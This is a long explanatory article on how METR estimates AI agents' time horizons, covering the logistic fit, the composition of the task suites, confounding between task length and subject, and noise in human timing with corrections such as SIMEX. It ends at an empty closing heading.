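# Estimating AI time horizons from few and noisy long tasks

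## What a time horizon is and how it is calculated

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. Evaluators estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's test results. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, the fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. An agent here is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files over many steps.

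METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025. It studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a good deal of free access to their models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, plotted the time horizons of models released since 2019 against their release dates and found roughly exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Each point on the chart is a statistical estimate,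 and the estimates for the strongest models rest on fairly few long tasks, because such tasks are expensive to build and to time.

### Human time as the yardstick

A conventional benchmark scores a model by the share of a fixed set of problems it solves. As scores approach the maximum, developers move on to a harder benchmark with its own scale, which leaves no common unit for comparing GPT-2, a text-completion model from 2019, with an agent that writes software for hours. METR researcher David Rein said in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the team wanted a single vertical axis for tracking progress over many years. The time a task takes a human can serve as that axis because it applies to both a two-second question and a full day of programming.

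A more substantive reason for measuring task length was that models in 2025 could answer very hard exam questions and still fail at fairly simple office work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributed this to trouble stringing together long sequences of actions, more than to missing skill or knowledge at any single step. A measure of length should detect that weakness, which a measure of how few people can answer a question would miss.

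A task's length is different from its difficulty. Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, though the second is harder in an obvious sense. Rein answered that METR deliberately leaves out expertise and hopes to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires. He conceded that this idea is hard to define, and one of his own examples shows why. In one of METR's long tasks, the agent must find two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Much of the work is knowing which published attack to adapt, so the task is long partly because it requires expertise.

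The data moderately support using human time to measure how hard a task is for models. When Kwa and colleagues averaged success over all their models, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. But they also found that tasks of the same human length vary widely in how hard they are for models. Length is therefore a good guide to average difficulty over many tasks but a much weaker guide to the difficulty of any single task, which matters mainly when there are few tasks.

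### Where the tasks come from

METR's first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. Most of the tasks involved software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These fields are the most relevant to the risks METR studies, and a program can check the answers.

The shortest tasks are in SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), which METR wrote to measure early models that fail at everything longer. Each of its 66 tasks is a single step of a programmer's work and takes a person between one and thirty seconds. In one task, the agent sees four file names, including "credentials.txt" and "main.py", and has to pick the file most likely to contain a password.

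HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies the medium-length tasks and some of the longest. METR used 97 HCAST tasks in TH1, with lengths from about a minute to 30 hours. They are grouped into task families, which contain similar tasks that are often variants of one problem. In a typical task of just under an hour, the agent must write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from a few example files.

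RE-Bench contributes seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, and METR counts each as eight hours long. In one, the agent receives a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text) are in scrambled order, and it must restore as much of the model's original performance as it can. To do this, it has to investigate the damage and probably do some retraining.

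METR treats a task as a coherent unit of work that cannot be trivially split up. A thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's example of a task lasting many hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new bug that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### From test runs to a horizon

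To calculate a time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The evaluator averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back, so one very slow worker has less effect on the result than in an ordinary mean. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about two and a half hours, while the ordinary mean is three hours and forty minutes. Where METR has no usable baseline, it estimates the task length instead.

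Next the agent attempts every task several times, starting fresh each time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a graded score, which METR converts to a success or failure using a threshold meant to represent human performance. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

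The evaluator now has a long table with one row per run, giving the task's length and the outcome. To this table METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon in the same unit as t, and β is a positive slope that sets how quickly p falls as t increases. ln is the natural logarithm, and exp is the exponential function. The task lengths are known, so the fit estimates only h and β for each agent. Logistic regression chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that large families do not dominate the fit. Nine variants of one problem, for example, together count as three tasks.

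The formula uses logarithms because ratios of task length matter more than differences. An extra half hour quadruples the length of a ten-minute task but adds only 5% to a ten-hour task. The odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) equal (h/t)^β, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^β, or by 2 when β = 1. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's model with base-2 logarithms, which gives the same curve but multiplies the slope by ln 2, or about 0.69. Slopes from publications that use different bases are comparable only after this conversion.

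Reading off the 50% horizon takes no further work. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half. For the 80% horizon, one asks at what length the odds of success are 0.8/0.2, or 4:

(h/t)^β = 4, and therefore t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The same calculation gives the horizon for any other success rate q, with (1 − q)/q in place of 1/4. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the ratio between them depends only on the slope.

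### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, had the longest horizon METR had reported. METR (2026) lists that first estimate as 289 minutes, or 4 hours and 49 minutes. The 80% horizon was just 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Dividing 289 by 27 gives 10.7, and the slope follows:

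β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.58

With h and β in hand, the formula yields a prediction at every length.

| Task length for a skilled human | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 52 hours | 20% |

This curve is shallow, since each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by only a third. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues had measured earlier in 2025, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to steeper slopes of between about 0.77 and 1. The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because TH1 had no 52-hour task.

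The Decoder noted that 27 minutes was about what older models managed, and concluded that Opus 4.5 was better mainly on longer tasks. The curve is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. A January 2026 METR note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors cautions that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because one cannot fit the top and bottom of a two-parameter curve separately. Suppose an agent with Opus 4.5's results improved on the very longest tasks and stayed the same on all others. The best fit might then move to h = 400 minutes and β = 0.5. The estimated 80% horizon would fall to 400/16, or 25 minutes, even though the agent had not become worse at any task.

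The Opus 4.5 figures are out of date. METR revised the 50% estimate to 320 minutes in January 2026, when it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks (TH1.1). It has since measured stronger models and moved on to newer, harder tasks (TH2). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on these tasks in November. The example is still useful because Opus 4.5 was close to being too capable for the tasks it was tested on to measure.

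### Two misreadings

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, expressed as the time humans take to do them. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work on its own, but the agent's working time does not enter the calculation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would write in stages. An agent with a five-hour horizon may need well under an hour for a task that takes a human five hours. An agent that runs unattended for a whole day may have a short horizon if it accomplishes little in that time.

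An agent's success rate near its horizon is an average over tasks, and it is also a misreading to assume that the agent has an even chance on each one. METR published a breakdown for GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall rate was near 50% mostly because it could do some of these tasks and could not do others. Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition accordingly treats the success curve as an average over tasks of a given length, drawn from a larger population of tasks, and the horizon as the length at which this average equals the chosen rate.

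Running each task twelve times instead of six would give an evaluator more information about the third of tasks whose results vary, but almost none about the rest. If the suite had happened to contain a few more tasks of the kind GPT-5 always solves, GPT-5's measured horizon would have been longer, and repeating the runs would not have revealed this effect of chance in task selection. An evaluator with few tasks can detect it only by adding more tasks.

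### Why the long end decides the estimate for a strong model

The suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than a weak model's horizon. GPT-4o, whose horizon Kwa and colleagues estimated at about nine minutes, failed many tasks of about an hour, and these failures constrained its fitted curve. A strong model solves most of the short tasks, so the evaluator has to look for its failures among the tasks of 8 hours or more. The Opus 4.5 curve, with h = 289 minutes and β = 0.58, and a steeper curve, with h = 150 minutes and β = 1, both predict 71% success on one-hour tasks. On one-minute tasks they predict 96% and 99%, a difference that a few faulty tasks could hide. The difference is larger at eight hours, where the first curve predicts 43% and the second 24%. TH1 had 14 tasks of 8 hours or more. If all 14 had been exactly eight hours long, the first curve would have implied about six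 successes and the second about three, so a difference of three successes would have separated a horizon of nearly five hours from one of two and a half.

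## Choosing the tasks: how many at each length, and on what subjects

Only a few tasks determine a strong model's estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator chose. In a March 2026 analysis, METR ranked the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates, ahead of the choice of curve and errors in the task lengths. An estimate is less reliable if some range of lengths has very few tasks, or if most of the tasks in that range cover the same subject.

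### Spacing the lengths

The fitted curve treats each doubling of task length as an equal step, so it makes sense to spread the tasks evenly across doublings, with about as many between one and two hours as between one and two minutes. TH1's tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings. If METR had spread its 170 tasks evenly, each doubling would have contained about ten.

The number of tasks per doubling limits how finely a suite can measure. The fitted curve has to predict the same total number of successes as the agent had. In an evenly spaced suite with n tasks per doubling, shifting the curve right by one doubling adds n predicted successes. One more solved task therefore multiplies the horizon by about 2^(1/n), as long as the horizon lies well inside the suite's range of task lengths. This is an increase of about 7% with ten tasks per doubling and 12% with six.

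METR did not spread its tasks evenly, because its three sources cover very different lengths.

| Source | Tasks in TH1 | Tasks in TH1.1 | Task lengths | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of software work |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | About 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research |

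Only HCAST covers a wide range of both lengths and subjects. The full collection has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how models perform without written-out reasoning. The published tasks include building a basic web server and finding small changes to images that make a classifier mislabel them.

SWAA tasks mostly take between two and 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. TH1 had very few tasks in between, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that this limited how well they could measure horizons in that range. The gap probably affected GPT-3.5 the most. It solved 95% of the SWAA tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks, so its horizon had to lie in the gap, where there was almost no data to fit the curve to.

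An error there matters little today, because the gap affects one old model and the long-run trend spans so many doublings that a misplaced early point barely changes its slope. Having few tasks in a range of lengths is a bigger problem when the time horizons of the strongest current models fall in that range.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In 2025, the longest measured horizon rose from about one hour in March to nearly five in December. That December, the machine-learning researcher Shashwat Goel reported in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that TH1 had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, and that only six of those took more than two hours. According to Goel, most of the six were capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), cybersecurity exercises solved by finding a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. The subjects are less certain than the counts, because Goel was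 reading HCAST's published task descriptions and could not tell exactly which of the listed tasks METR had used.

One of the 2025 paper's authors disagreed with parts of the post in a reply under it, but put the limited number and distribution of tasks near the top of the reasons people read too much into time horizons. Goel also argued that developers could game such a small set of tasks, a concern more about training data than about the spread of task lengths.

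The Decoder then wrongly reported that METR's test "only covers 14 samples". The fit uses all 170 tasks in TH1. TH1 also happened to have 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, but these are not the 14 that Goel counted. Goel's tasks matter most for models with horizons of around two hours, such as GPT-5, while the 8-hour-plus tasks matter most for a model like Opus 4.5.

### What the gap did to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

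Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon of any model in March 2025, at 59 minutes. Goel pointed out that it succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 percentage points. A success rate above 50% on those tasks suggests a horizon longer than an hour, but the model never succeeded on the six tasks of two to four hours.

One can roughly estimate how these failures affected the fit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope on the original suite as roughly 0.6 in base-2 logarithms, or 0.87 in natural logarithms. The table applies that slope and a 59-minute horizon to the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

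| Task length | Tasks | Predicted success | Observed success | Surplus or shortfall, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 8 | 42% | About 60% | +1.4 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 6 | 29% | 0% | −1.7 |

Over the whole suite, the model's surpluses of successes relative to the curve's predictions must cancel its shortfalls. The shortfall at two to four hours offset the surplus at one to two hours. RE-Bench added to the shortfall, since the model succeeded in 4% of its runs there and the curve predicts 14% at eight hours. The fit could balance these shortfalls only by moving the curve towards shorter tasks, until it ran below the model's actual success rates on tasks of half an hour to two hours. Goel noticed this too. Both at half an hour to one hour and at one to two hours, the curve lies below the 95% confidence interval for the observed success rate.

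The failures at two to four hours probably lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon by only an eighth to a quarter. TH1 had about ten tasks per doubling of task length above one minute. By the rule of thumb above, the horizon would have been about 68 minutes if the model had solved two of the six tasks in that range, which is close to what the curve predicts. If it had kept up its 60% success rate, the horizon would have been about 76 minutes. These figures are rough because they ignore family weights and hold the slope fixed.

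Other readings of the same results move the estimate further. A straight line between the midpoints of the two ranges crosses 50% at about 95 minutes. In the discussion under his post, Goel proposed placing the horizon at the start of the first range with success below 50%, here two hours. These readings use the same few tasks, and the 15-point uncertainty around the 60% figure is enough to move the 95-minute estimate below 85 minutes.

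Goel suspected that the model failed all six tasks because Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity, since the skills are useful to attackers. That is possible, but chance is also a reasonable explanation. If the model could reliably solve 29% of all conceivable tasks of this length and always failed the rest, there would be about a 13% chance that six tasks drawn at random included none it could solve. Six tasks are too few to decide between the two explanations.

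Later evidence suggests that the gap did limited damage. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 56 minutes (the figure it then listed for TH1) to 60. The enlargement changed many tasks at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gap's effect, but a badly distorted estimate would probably have moved more.

### When length and subject change together

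Most of the six tasks were apparently CTFs, so a row of failures could equally mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled with length or that it struggled with cybersecurity. If the tasks had covered several subjects, the failures would have been decent evidence that length was the problem. Statisticians call such causes confounded, because they vary together in the data and their effects can't be separated.

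An invented example shows how confounding can mislead an evaluator. Suppose that an agent has these success rates:

| Task length | Software tasks | CTFs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 70% | 30% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 60% | 20% |

Within each subject, the agent's success rate falls by ten percentage points each time task length doubles. Suppose the suite has only software tasks at one to two hours and only CTFs at two to four. The evaluator sees success fall from 70% to 20%, fits a steep curve and reports a horizon of 1 hour and 50 minutes. The same calculation gives about 5 hours and 20 minutes on software tasks alone and less than half an hour on CTFs alone.

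Next, the developer trains the agent on CTFs until it is as good at them as at software. The evaluator now measures success rates of 70% on the shorter tasks and 60% on the longer ones, and the reported horizon rises to 5 hours and 20 minutes. The agent has improved at cybersecurity, but because the suite has no short CTFs, the evaluator could mistake this for an improvement at longer tasks. If the suite had both subjects at both lengths, the horizon would still rise, from 1 hour and 25 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes, because the agent has improved on half the tasks. But the evaluator could then see that all of the gain came from CTFs and that it was as large on short CTFs as on long ones.

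TH1 came fairly close to the confounded design at its long end, where seven of the 14 tasks were RE-Bench problems in machine-learning research. Kwa and colleagues' comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenAI's o3 shows the effect. o3's success rate was 65% on HCAST, against 58% for Claude, and 40% on RE-Bench, against 4%. That is about 6.8 more successes on HCAST and 2.5 more on RE-Bench. At ten tasks per doubling, these extra successes should put o3's horizon at about 112 minutes, close to the paper's figure of around 110. By this estimate, seven problems in a single subject supplied roughly a quarter of o3's lead.

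That does not make the lead false, since o3 was better on both sets of tasks. In one of several robustness checks, Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis without RE-Bench and found their results largely unchanged. But their main result was a trend over six years, which depends much less on any one group of tasks than a comparison of two models does.

A larger case was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated in early 2026 at just under 12 hours. Without the tasks whose text is public, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, and METR traced almost all of the difference to RE-Bench. On four of the five remaining RE-Bench problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. METR thought the scores seemed legitimate and noted that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization problems in general, where the aim is to maximize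 a measured score. Strength in one kind of problem had therefore added nearly five hours to an estimate that many people read as a general ability to do long tasks.

By then, RE-Bench made up only about a sixth of the tasks of 8 hours or more, down from half in TH1. It could still have this effect because Opus 4.6's time horizon was so close to the length of the suite's longest tasks that few other results constrained its curve.

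Long and short tasks differ in messiness as well as subject. Kwa and colleagues scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 awkward features of real work it had, such as a changing environment or no way for the agent to check its answer. Longer tasks tended to be messier, and very few short tasks were messy at all. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. Some of the drop in success along the curve may therefore be due to messiness rather than length, and an agent that gets better at messy tasks will appear to have gotten better at long ones.

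Some of the confounding between task length and kind of work is unavoidable, because no evaluator can keep the kind of work constant from one second to 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues describe tasks of under a minute as mostly testing professional knowledge. Ten minutes is enough for the easiest meaningful step of a software project, such as configuring a common package, and a project worth paying for on its own takes at least about an hour.

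Average success still falls as tasks get longer when the very short SWAA tasks are left out, so length is not merely a stand-in for the source of a task. In the discussion of Goel's post, one reader refitted the relationship without those tasks and found that success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length, compared with 7.2 when they were included. The decline therefore does not come from mixing one-step questions with real projects. The points scattered more widely around the line, as expected over a narrower range of lengths. This check cannot separate length from messiness or subject, but it shows that the relationship holds at the lengths where current models are tested.

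### Task families and their weights

Confounding also occurs on a smaller scale when several tasks are versions of one problem. For example, HCAST has a family of tasks that ask the agent to construct a crossword on a 3×3 grid, a 5×5 grid and so on. An agent that succeeds at one version will often succeed at the next, so ten versions provide much less information than ten unrelated tasks. Families in TH1.1 range from 1 to 20 tasks.

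METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. This is a compromise between counting every task in full and weighting each task by 1/n, which makes every family count as one task. The table shows a family's total weight under each rule.

| Tasks in the family | Every task in full | Weight 1/√n | Weight 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
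| 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 1 |

Counting every task in full is right if results within a family are unrelated, once length is taken into account. The 1/n rule is right if they are always the same. For the cases in between, survey statisticians use a standard formula for how many independent observations n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. METR's weights match this formula when ρ is 0.33 for a family of four, 0.25 for nine and 0.18 for 20. In effect, METR assumes a moderate correlation that is somewhat weaker in larger families.

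The weights also change how much each of the three sources counts. The 66 SWAA tasks in TH1 belong to only five families, so together they count as at most 18 tasks. The 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46 families and count as at most 67. METR treats each of the seven RE-Bench problems as its own family, so they all keep their full weight. SWAA's share of the total falls from 39% to around 20%. RE-Bench's share rises from 4% to about 8%, even though its tasks all share one subject and one length and the weighting is meant to prevent repetitive tasks from dominating.

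The choice of weights matters little in practice. METR found that removing them changes its estimates by less than 10%, whereas its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. The weights don't correct for confounding between subject and length. If five CTFs come from five different families, each gets full weight, even though an agent that is weak at cybersecurity may fail all of them for the same reason.

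### What a better spread would cost

The most direct remedy for a range of lengths with too few tasks is to include the same number of tasks in every doubling of length, but longer tasks require much more human work. Ten tasks in each doubling from one hour to 32 hours, with three successful human baselines per task, would require about 1,300 hours of successful skilled work, more than half of it in the last doubling. Only about half of the attempts that Kwa and colleagues collected on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, so the total could be twice as large once failed attempts are included. For comparison, all the human baselines in their paper took 2,529 hours.

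In the January note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors called both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive". The author wrote that the team had done as little as it could to establish a sufficiently robust result, and had put the quality of tasks ahead of their number. About 170 tasks were enough at first, but by 2026 the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem.

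An evaluator needs fewer tasks if they are concentrated near the horizons of the models being measured, where each result is most informative. But horizons move quickly. A suite built around one-hour tasks in early 2025 would have been poorly placed for Opus 4.5 by the end of the year. Spacing tasks evenly across lengths requires more tasks, but the evaluator does not have to guess the next model's horizon.

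Separating the effect of length from that of subject requires several subjects at every length. Four subjects over the nine doublings from four minutes to 32 hours make 36 combinations. Five tasks in each would make 180, somewhat more than the 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1. Some combinations would be hard to fill. It is hard to think of a five-minute machine learning research problem that resembles an eight-hour one, and a 20-hour CTF needs an expert to write it and more experts to attempt it. Five tasks per combination would also be too few to estimate a horizon for each subject with any confidence. They would mainly ensure that the results at a given length never depended on a single subject.

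How many subjects to include depends partly on what the horizon should mean. In follow-up work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually than for software tasks, partly because of the models' poor perception. Adding a few such tasks to the software ones would lower the estimate, and a cluster of them at a single length would distort the curve, as the CTFs may have done. David Rein told Filan that METR has kept to a few technical fields partly because AI developers concentrate on them. He accepted the objection that a suite chosen this way overestimates what the models can do in other fields.

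An evaluator can also write down a selection rule before running any models. The rule would set how many tasks to include at each length and in each subject, what checks a task must pass, and what happens when one fails. TH1 came close to this with its SWAA tasks. Their writers produced 71 without testing any model on them, then removed those that more than one human had failed, which left 66.

METR had no comparable rule for its longer tasks, though it had published general principles for choosing them. When it revised the suite in January 2026, the estimated trend changed slightly. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and called this a natural consequence of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". It said the revision had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

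A rule could also limit a subtler bias. According to the January note, METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. An evaluator who works this way may unintentionally choose long tasks that test whatever current models are bad at. The first model to overcome that weakness would then seem to make a sudden jump in the length of tasks it can do.

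A quota rule means the evaluator has to turn away good tasks. If the quota for 12-hour software tasks is full and nobody has written a 12-hour cybersecurity task, another excellent software task has to wait, even though the suite is short of long tasks. That is hard to accept when each long task takes so much work to build. The evaluator also has to know how long tasks take before filling the quotas, and for most of METR's longest tasks that time is an estimate.

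## Timing humans and scoring agents on long tasks

METR's fit treats every task length as exact, although METR has only estimated the length of most tasks of 8 hours or more. An agent's success rate depends on its software, its budget and the rules for scoring its runs, and evaluators can reasonably choose these differently.

### Measured and estimated times

METR's contractors generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Their times differ so much that the choice of average matters. METR uses the geometric mean, and the ordinary mean would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer, according to the January note for METR.

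METR has no usable measurement of human completion time for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, either because nobody was available to attempt the task or because too few people succeeded. For these tasks, METR uses the time from a quality check or an estimate by a researcher, who may consult an expert.

METR had baselines for only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. It used estimates for 29% of all tasks, which works out to about one in five of the shorter ones. When METR enlarged the TH1 suite, the number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31, but the number with baselines fell from six to five. In the same update, METR changed the recorded length of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept.

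### How far off the lengths are

In its March 2026 analysis, METR estimated the error in these lengths. It assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and it estimated the typical size of that factor from tasks that several people had completed. To measure the error in researchers' estimates, it used tasks whose length a researcher had estimated before anyone completed them. METR found that about 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

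Averaging several baselines reduces the error. The table converts METR's two fitted spreads into ranges, assuming that different people's errors are independent.

| Source of the task length | Standard deviation of the error, in natural logarithms | 80% of values fall within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Two baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 |

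On these figures, an estimate is about half as informative as a baseline. A task that METR puts at eight hours could plausibly take anywhere from two to 30 hours.

Alexander Barry, who has analyzed time-horizon data for METR, gave a less favorable figure in a forum comment. He recalled being told that only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the average baseline. This second-hand figure fits the analysis fairly well, because baselines also have errors, and with the spreads in the table about 60% of estimates would land within a factor of three of a single baseline.

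METR can only run this check on tasks that somebody has completed. Most of the long tasks have no successful baseline, so applying the factor of four to them is an extrapolation. People may well be worse at guessing the length of a 20-hour project than of a two-hour one.

### Why the longest lengths are probably too long

Overestimates and underestimates of task length roughly cancel in the middle of the range but not at the top. Suppose a suite has nine tasks that truly take 4 hours, nine that take 8 and nine that take 16, with none longer. In each group, a researcher estimates three tasks correctly, three at half their true length and three at double. Three tasks are then recorded at 32 hours, and all of them really take 16. Six are recorded at 16 hours, and three of those really take 8. Nine are recorded at 8 hours, of which three really take 4, three take 8 and three take 16, so the overestimates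 and underestimates balance.

Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out among the longest tasks because the suite has no 32-hour or 64-hour tasks that the researcher could have underestimated. METR thinks the time estimates for most of its own longest tasks are probably too high for the same reason.

This inflates the 50% horizon only when the horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. In the example, a model that solves half of the tasks recorded at 16 hours would get a 16-hour horizon, although those tasks typically take about 11 hours. The 80% horizon is biased downward for models in general. If a task that really takes eight hours is recorded as taking one hour, the agent's failures on it count as failures on a one-hour task, which lowers the estimated length at which success drops to 80%.

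### Two attempts at a correction

As a simple first correction, METR lowered every recorded task length above 8 hours to exactly 8. It considers this cap cautious because it has good reason to think that several tasks take at least 8 hours. The cap reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons.

That fall is hard to interpret, because shortening the tasks shortens the horizons whether or not the original lengths were wrong. The cap also doesn't correct errors below 8 hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours. METR was somewhat reassured that some models' horizons stayed above 8 hours, because this suggests that a few greatly exaggerated lengths were not producing the high estimates. That seems right, but no task is longer than 8 hours once the cap is in place, so a capped horizon of ten hours would mean only that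 the curve was still above 50% at the longest tasks.

The other correction, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), takes advantage of the fact that an analyst can't remove the noise from the task lengths but can easily add more. METR multiplied the recorded lengths by further random factors, with the spreads it had estimated for baselines and estimates, and refitted the horizon. It did this for 200 simulated datasets at each of several noise levels, then described how the horizon grew as the noise increased:

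horizon with added noise = observed horizon × exp(kλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the variance already in the data, and k is a growth rate estimated from the simulations. The formula gives the observed horizon when λ is 0, and the data have twice the original noise variance when λ is 1. Setting λ to −1 would, in principle, remove all the noise, so the corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by exp(−k).

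The correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. That corresponds to a k of about 0.45, so doubling the noise had lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average. On private tasks alone, the horizon fell 26%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Taking its variants together, METR estimates a likely reduction of 25% to 40%. The 50% horizons of models older than Opus 4.5 hardly changed, as expected if the bias appears only near the top of the suite. METR thinks 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%.

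METR warns against relying on these numbers because the simulation results varied widely. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes increased it by 150%. Reversing a 150% increase gives a 60% reduction, and METR does not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The method must also assume that the trend continues into a region it can't simulate.

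The size of the correction also depends on the choice of curve. When METR made all models share a single slope, SIMEX reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The shared-slope fit had started from a much lower estimate, and the two corrected figures were 13 minutes apart. This is some reason to think that Opus 4.6's horizon was closer to eight hours than to twelve, though both figures assume the same amount of noise in the task lengths.

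### What happens to failed attempts

Another error probably makes tasks look too short. METR averages only successful human attempts, so someone who gives up on a task after eight hours has no effect on the task's estimated length, even though the attempt suggests that the task is long. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. The third person would have needed at least eight hours, and including that minimum raises the mean to four. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for data like these, in which some times are known only to exceed a certain value.

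According to the January note, METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If someone misreads the instructions and submits a wrong answer after 20 minutes, it would be odd to conclude that the task generally takes people longer than 20 minutes. But about half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed, and so many failures probably contain some information about task length.

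The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking the failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

This is about as large as the SIMEX correction and goes in the opposite direction. If both applied to Opus 4.6, a 36% cut followed by a 28% to 47% increase would leave its horizon at 82% to 94% of the original. The corrections come from separate analyses and may not combine this simply, but an evaluator who applied only one would probably overcorrect.

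ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in the human times in its confidence intervals. This widened them by only 14%, because they already allowed for the larger uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite. An error shared by all the baselines would matter more, because the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if every recorded time were off in the same direction by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

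### Why the trend holds up better than the horizons

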